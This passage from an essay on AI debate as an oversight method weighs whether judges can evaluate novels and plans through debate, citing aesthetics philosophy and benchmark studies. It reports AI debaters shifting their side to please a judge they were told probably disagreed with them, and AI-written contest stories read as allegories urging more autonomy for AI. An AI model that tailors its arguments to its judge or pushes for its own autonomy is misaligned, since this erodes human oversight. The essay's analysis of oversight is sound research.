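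Separate copies of an AI debater can't adjust their answers to each other in this way. But comparing their answers doesn't prove whether the code is flawed. The copies may disagree because the model never settled that detail, or agree because they share a mistake.

Auditors could get some of the same benefit by interviewing members of a human team separately. Bodkin and colleagues instead have the team answer together. This suits their aim of finding out whether the team as a whole understands the work, but it lets people adjust their answers to what they have just heard.

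Memory also helps an honest author correct a slip or explain how two answers fit together. The interactive-proof method can allow memory because its checks refer to something the author can't change. If a schedule gives one speaker two talks at ten o'clock, the organiser will see the clash when looking at the schedule, however the system steers the conversation.

### What an opposing expert adds

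A prepared questioner can discover what an author doesn't know, but may not recognise a false answer that sounds right. An opposing expert who knows the work as well as the author does can point to the line of code that shows the answer is false. This gives the judge evidence about the code and not just about the author. The short-story experiments, in which judges did better with debate than with consultancy, support having an opponent. But those judges hadn't read the stories, while thesis examiners and auditors study the work beforehand, so an opponent might help them less.

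Experts who object also need somebody neutral to hear them. Thiokol's engineers knew the joints well and objected strongly, but the NASA managers who questioned them also decided whether to pass the objection on. According to the Commission, the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' original advice or their continuing opposition.

An opponent can also make authors less candid. Bodkin and colleagues want their audits to be friendly, with no effect on anyone's performance review, so that people will admit what they don't understand. An engineer who expects an opponent to exploit every admission has a reason not to admit anything. An auditor could avoid this by questioning the engineer first, with no opponent present, and writing down the answers as commitments. An opposing expert could then search the code for anything that contradicts them. If the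 engineer had said that both modules round half a cent up, the expert would only need to point to one line that rounds it down.

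## Debating literary merit and strategic soundness

An opposing expert can refute the shop's engineer by pointing to one line of code, because everyone agrees on what rounding down means. Two people who have read the whole novel and disagree about its middle third can't settle their dispute this way. Some disputes about plans are similar, such as whether the clinic should open in the town centre or a poorer suburb. In these cases the judge lacks both the time to examine the whole artifact and an agreed test for the flaw.

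### How critics support their judgements

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley divided remarks about art into two kinds. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can confirm that a novel has many characters, or that a play has a reconciliation scene in its fifth act. But it takes taste to see that a poem is tightly knit or that a novel's characters never come to life. Seeing that a work is "slack" also takes taste, by which Sibley meant an ability to notice things, not a personal preference.

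Sibley thought that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, but that no list of ordinary features guarantees them. Intelligence is different, because nobody can deny that someone who can solve enough hard problems is intelligent. But regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and a painting can have all the pale colours and gentle curves that people associate with delicacy and still be insipid. More precise words wouldn't help, in Sibley's view, because the quality depends on one exact combination of features, and a slight change could ruin it. This goes further than the claim that experts have tacit knowledge, because it implies that even an editor who could list every relevant feature of the novel would not have proved that it is slack.

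He did allow that a description can rule out a quality. For example, a painting that consists only of pale blue and grey bars can't be garish. But that description covers the whole painting. A few pale patches wouldn't rule out garishness, because the rest could be bright orange. So these exceptions don't provide short witnesses either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes a related view that Arnold Isenberg published in 1949. A critic might praise a painting for the wavelike contour formed by the figures in the foreground. Isenberg thought that the critic was giving "directions for perceiving", which help other people see in the painting what the critic has seen. He didn't think the critic was arguing from the principle that such contours make paintings better, because nobody believes that principle.

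Sibley listed the ways critics help people see a work's qualities. They point out details, such as the tiny Icarus in a Bruegel painting and the ploughman who doesn't notice him fall. They name the quality they want people to see, use metaphors, ask how the picture would look if one colour were lighter, repeat themselves and gesture. These methods assume that the audience can look at the work. When a critic points to a dull dinner scene in a novel, someone who has read the book may suddenly see what was wrong with the middle third. A judge who has read only that scene can't see this, however good their taste.

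Sibley also imagined someone who has no taste and hides it by working out rules, such as "pale, curved things tend to be delicate." This person would often be right, but they wouldn't notice if someone falsely told them an object was delicate and explained why. A judge who knows the novel only from excerpts is about as easy to deceive, and one of the debaters has a reason to deceive them.

### General reasons for a judge who hasn't read the book

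Some philosophers reply that critics do rely on general principles, though weaker ones than Isenberg had in mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Stephen Davies proposed principles that hold only for a type of work, such as Hollywood Westerns. John Bender proposed principles about tendencies, which say that a given feature usually, but not always, makes a work better.

The encyclopedia raises three objections. First, restricting a principle to one type of work leaves fewer exceptions, but Davies gives no reason to think it leaves none. Second, critics don't talk in probabilities, and one who called a film "almost certainly good" would sound as if they hadn't seen it. Third, critics can learn such principles only by first judging many works directly, in which case they don't seem to need the principles.

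The last two objections have little force in a debate, because the judge hasn't read the novel and a probable verdict is better than none. Other people have read and judged many novels, so the judge can rely on their experience. This seems to be the best defense of debate against Sibley and Isenberg, since it gives the judge a reason to change their mind about a book without having to perceive what is wrong with it.

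A debater can still choose which principle to cite. Suppose readers have judged 100 thrillers in which the danger stays the same for 100,000 words, and found 80 of them slack. The judge could then be 80% sure that the constructed novel is slack too. The author replies that the novel is a comic thriller, and that readers found only eight of the 20 comic ones slack. The critic replies that three of those 20 were as long as this one, and all three were slack. Every claim is true and easy to check, but the judge has to decide which comparison matters most, and the most specific one rests on three books instead of 100.

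Sibley later defended one kind of general reason, arguing that it makes sense to call a work good because it is comical or balanced, but not because it lasts twelve minutes. If the debaters agreed that the middle third was slack, the judge would therefore need little persuading that this was a fault, but it is harder to show from the scenes that the middle third is slack.

The judge may be able to settle what type of book it is. Kendall Walton argued in 1970 that the aesthetic qualities people perceive in a work depend on the category they place it in. He imagined a society that makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but with surfaces that stick out from the wall in various ways. People used to guernicas might find Picasso's flat version cold or dull instead of violent. Walton thought it was correct to see the painting as violent, because Picasso intended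 it as a painting and lived in a society that had paintings.

A debater can point to evidence of this kind, which lies outside the artifact. If the author described the novel as a thriller in a letter to the publisher, the critic's complaint about the middle third is stronger than it would be for a leisurely family chronicle. The judge can read the letter without reading the book.

### AI judges of whole books

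AI debaters could probably find suitable passages to quote. Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, gave models the full text of a novel and a piece of literary criticism with one quotation removed, and asked them to supply the quotation. On 292 examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 62.5% of the time and human experts 50%. The experts' score suggests that a critic's claim often fits more than one passage, but a debater can use any passage that makes the point.

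*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compares three ways for an AI model to judge the merit of a whole book: assessing the parts and combining the results, updating one assessment while reading, and assessing a summary. Yang and Jin collected 600 newly published books with their average ratings and a number of reader reviews. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, or about 91,000 words, and the longest was about as long as the constructed novel. Updating one assessment while reading worked worst. Combining assessments of the parts was best for details, while using summaries took less computing. A small model that Yang and Jin trained to work from summaries agreed with human evaluations better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o did.

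Combining assessments of the parts did comparatively well, which is more encouraging for factored evaluation than the constructed novel is. But readers can give a book a low rating for clumsy prose or lifeless characters, which show up in almost any chapter. A method could predict ratings fairly well from such local faults and still miss that the middle of the book drags.

Average ratings also hide how much readers disagree. A book that everyone finds mediocre can have the same average as one that half its readers love and half abandon. A single verdict on the second book's merit would leave out this split, which is the most important fact about how people read it.

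AI judges may also have different tastes from human readers. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* gives a small example from a contest for AI-written stories. When the critic started reading the winner and runners-up, they seemed "not especially good", while ChatGPT rated them very highly. One critic's first impression can't show which judgment was right. But if an AI judge shares the preferences of the AI debaters or the AI author, an argument that persuades the judge might not persuade a human reader.

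### A theme that most judges reportedly missed

The same competition led to a dispute about a pattern that can't be seen in any single story. The writer Gwern reported that many of the entries could be read as allegories about chatbots, typically about how powerless AI systems are and why people should give them more autonomy. Gwern said most of the judges hadn't noticed this when they read the semifinalists. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a discussion started by the user networked on the forum Hacker News, quotes the report.

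One participant then read "The Tallyman", a horror story about a creature that collects debts, and found no allegory. This reader suspected the obsession was Gwern's and remarked that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half of the stories. Another agreed that the creature stood for an AI but couldn't find the moral. Gwern answered by quoting passages in which the creature talks like a bored clerk, can't break its own rules, and sounds almost regretful when it has to collect the full debt.

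The quotations show that the story contains a rule-bound creature that displays something like regret, but they don't settle whether the story is an argument for giving AI more freedom. The judges may have missed that theme or correctly seen none. The people in this argument still disagreed even though they could read the whole story, which takes far less time to read than a novel.

Comparing the contest entries with similar stories by people could do more to resolve the dispute than further quotations. Both sides could first agree on what counts as such an allegory. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from could then look for it in a random mixture of the two groups. If they found it equally often in both, the pattern would be weak evidence about AI writing. If they found it mostly in the contest entries, Gwern's case would be much stronger, even if each reading remained debatable.

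### Judging plans before anyone tries them

Events may eventually show who was right about a strategy, an advantage that literary judgements lack. But the judge has to decide beforehand, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Research proposals are a useful test, because experts regularly judge them before anyone does the work.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Their benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the result is only modest evidence that Fable 5 shares the researchers' judgement at all.

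Human agreement reached 77% after the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and after Baig and colleagues kept only the labels for which the researchers reported strong confidence. Agreement would presumably be lower on ordinary proposals. The discussions may have improved the researchers' judgement by bringing up facts that some of them had overlooked, but people can also converge because one colleague argues well, and the agreement figure can't distinguish between these explanations.

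A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, thought neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made enough effort. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Another commenter raised the idea of having AI agents debate more. More debate might well help if the judges lacked a fact, such as that another team had tried the method and failed. It would help less if two researchers knew the same facts but disagreed about which problems would matter in five years.

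The benchmark also couldn't show that debate had made an AI judge better than the researchers. Baig and colleagues measure whether a model picks the proposal that experienced researchers prefer, so a model that correctly disagreed with them would lose points. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. It uses reviewers' soundness scores as the standard for 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions.

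*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people pursued. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

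In a debate about a plan, a judge who sees only a few excerpts can more easily tell whether the plan is well presented than whether it will succeed, because success depends on how its parts fit together and on outside conditions. If AI systems are better at presenting plans than at making sound ones, excerpts will tend to make their plans look better than they are.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions about research and engineering choices, reports that many models change their answers when the order of the two options is swapped. It therefore asks each question in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right both times. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% under ordinary marking and zero under this rule.

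### Debates on questions without a right answer

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) instead used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The researchers first asked four AI models each question several times in different words, and kept only the questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker AI judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

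The experiment shows what affected the judge's verdicts, though nobody could measure whether they were right. When the debaters argued simultaneously, each model defended both sides of every question, and Carro and colleagues also swapped the order of the arguments. On average, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, whichever model defended it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal. It could also be partly because some of the dilemmas were fairly one-sided.

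The outcome also depended on which model was debating. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time by a measure that balanced the sides and the order, presumably by winning the questions on which the judge could be persuaded. When the debaters took turns instead, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The first speaker seemed to have the advantage in the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, so it isn't safe to correct for order by assuming that the same speaking position always has the advantage.

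The models were more persuasive when they defended what they had previously said they believed. This is some evidence that honesty helps in debate, although a sincere belief can be false. But when another AI model compared individual arguments, it tended to rate those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, so a judge can't use clarity as a sign of sincerity.

Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described the judge as someone who probably disagreed with it. The models often switched to the judge's supposed view, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. In a debate about the novel, both debaters might likewise prefer to argue for the judge's existing view of slow books. Assigning sides avoids this, but one debater may then have to defend a view it doesn't hold.

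### Facts, standards and advocacy

A verdict alone doesn't show why one side won a debate. The debate may have uncovered a fact that both debaters accept or shown that they apply different standards, or one debater may simply have argued better.

The clinic's location shows how a debate can separate facts from standards. Suppose both debaters come to accept these forecasts of yearly visits:

| Location | Visits by people who already have a doctor | Visits by people who don't |
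|---|---|---|
| Town centre | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Poorer suburb | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The planner prefers the town centre because it would have 9,000 visits instead of 6,000. The critic prefers the suburb because it would serve more people who have no doctor. If a visit by someone without a doctor counts twice as much as any other, both locations score 10,000. The suburb is better if those visits count for more, and the town centre is better if they count for less.

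The debate hasn't settled where the clinic should open, but it has reduced a vague argument about strategy to one choice. The owners can make that choice without reading the other 500 steps. It would be a mistake for the judge to make it for them based on a moving speech about the suburb.

To find out how much advocacy matters, the judge or a group of similar judges could hear the debate four times. Each debater would argue each side, once speaking first and once speaking second.

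| Result of the four debates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same side always wins | The evidence favours that side, or the judge already did |
| The same debater always wins | That debater is the better advocate |
| The same speaking position always wins | The order decided the verdict |

The judge's prejudices could still explain the first result. Using judges who begin with opposite opinions would help. If people who like slow novels and people who don't both move towards the critic's view, the evidence is more likely to be the reason. Both groups could still misread passages taken out of context in the same way.

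The debaters might both accept a list of what happens in the novel's middle third, the letter in which the author calls the book a thriller, and the principle that thriller readers usually want the danger to grow. The judge could then report that the book is probably slack as a thriller, but that this matters less to readers who want to spend time with its characters. If the debaters still disagreed about whether the politeness in chapter 15 is cold, more quotations might not help. At 250 words a minute, a person can read the novel in 20 hours, and it may be worth asking several people to do so for a book that took years to write.
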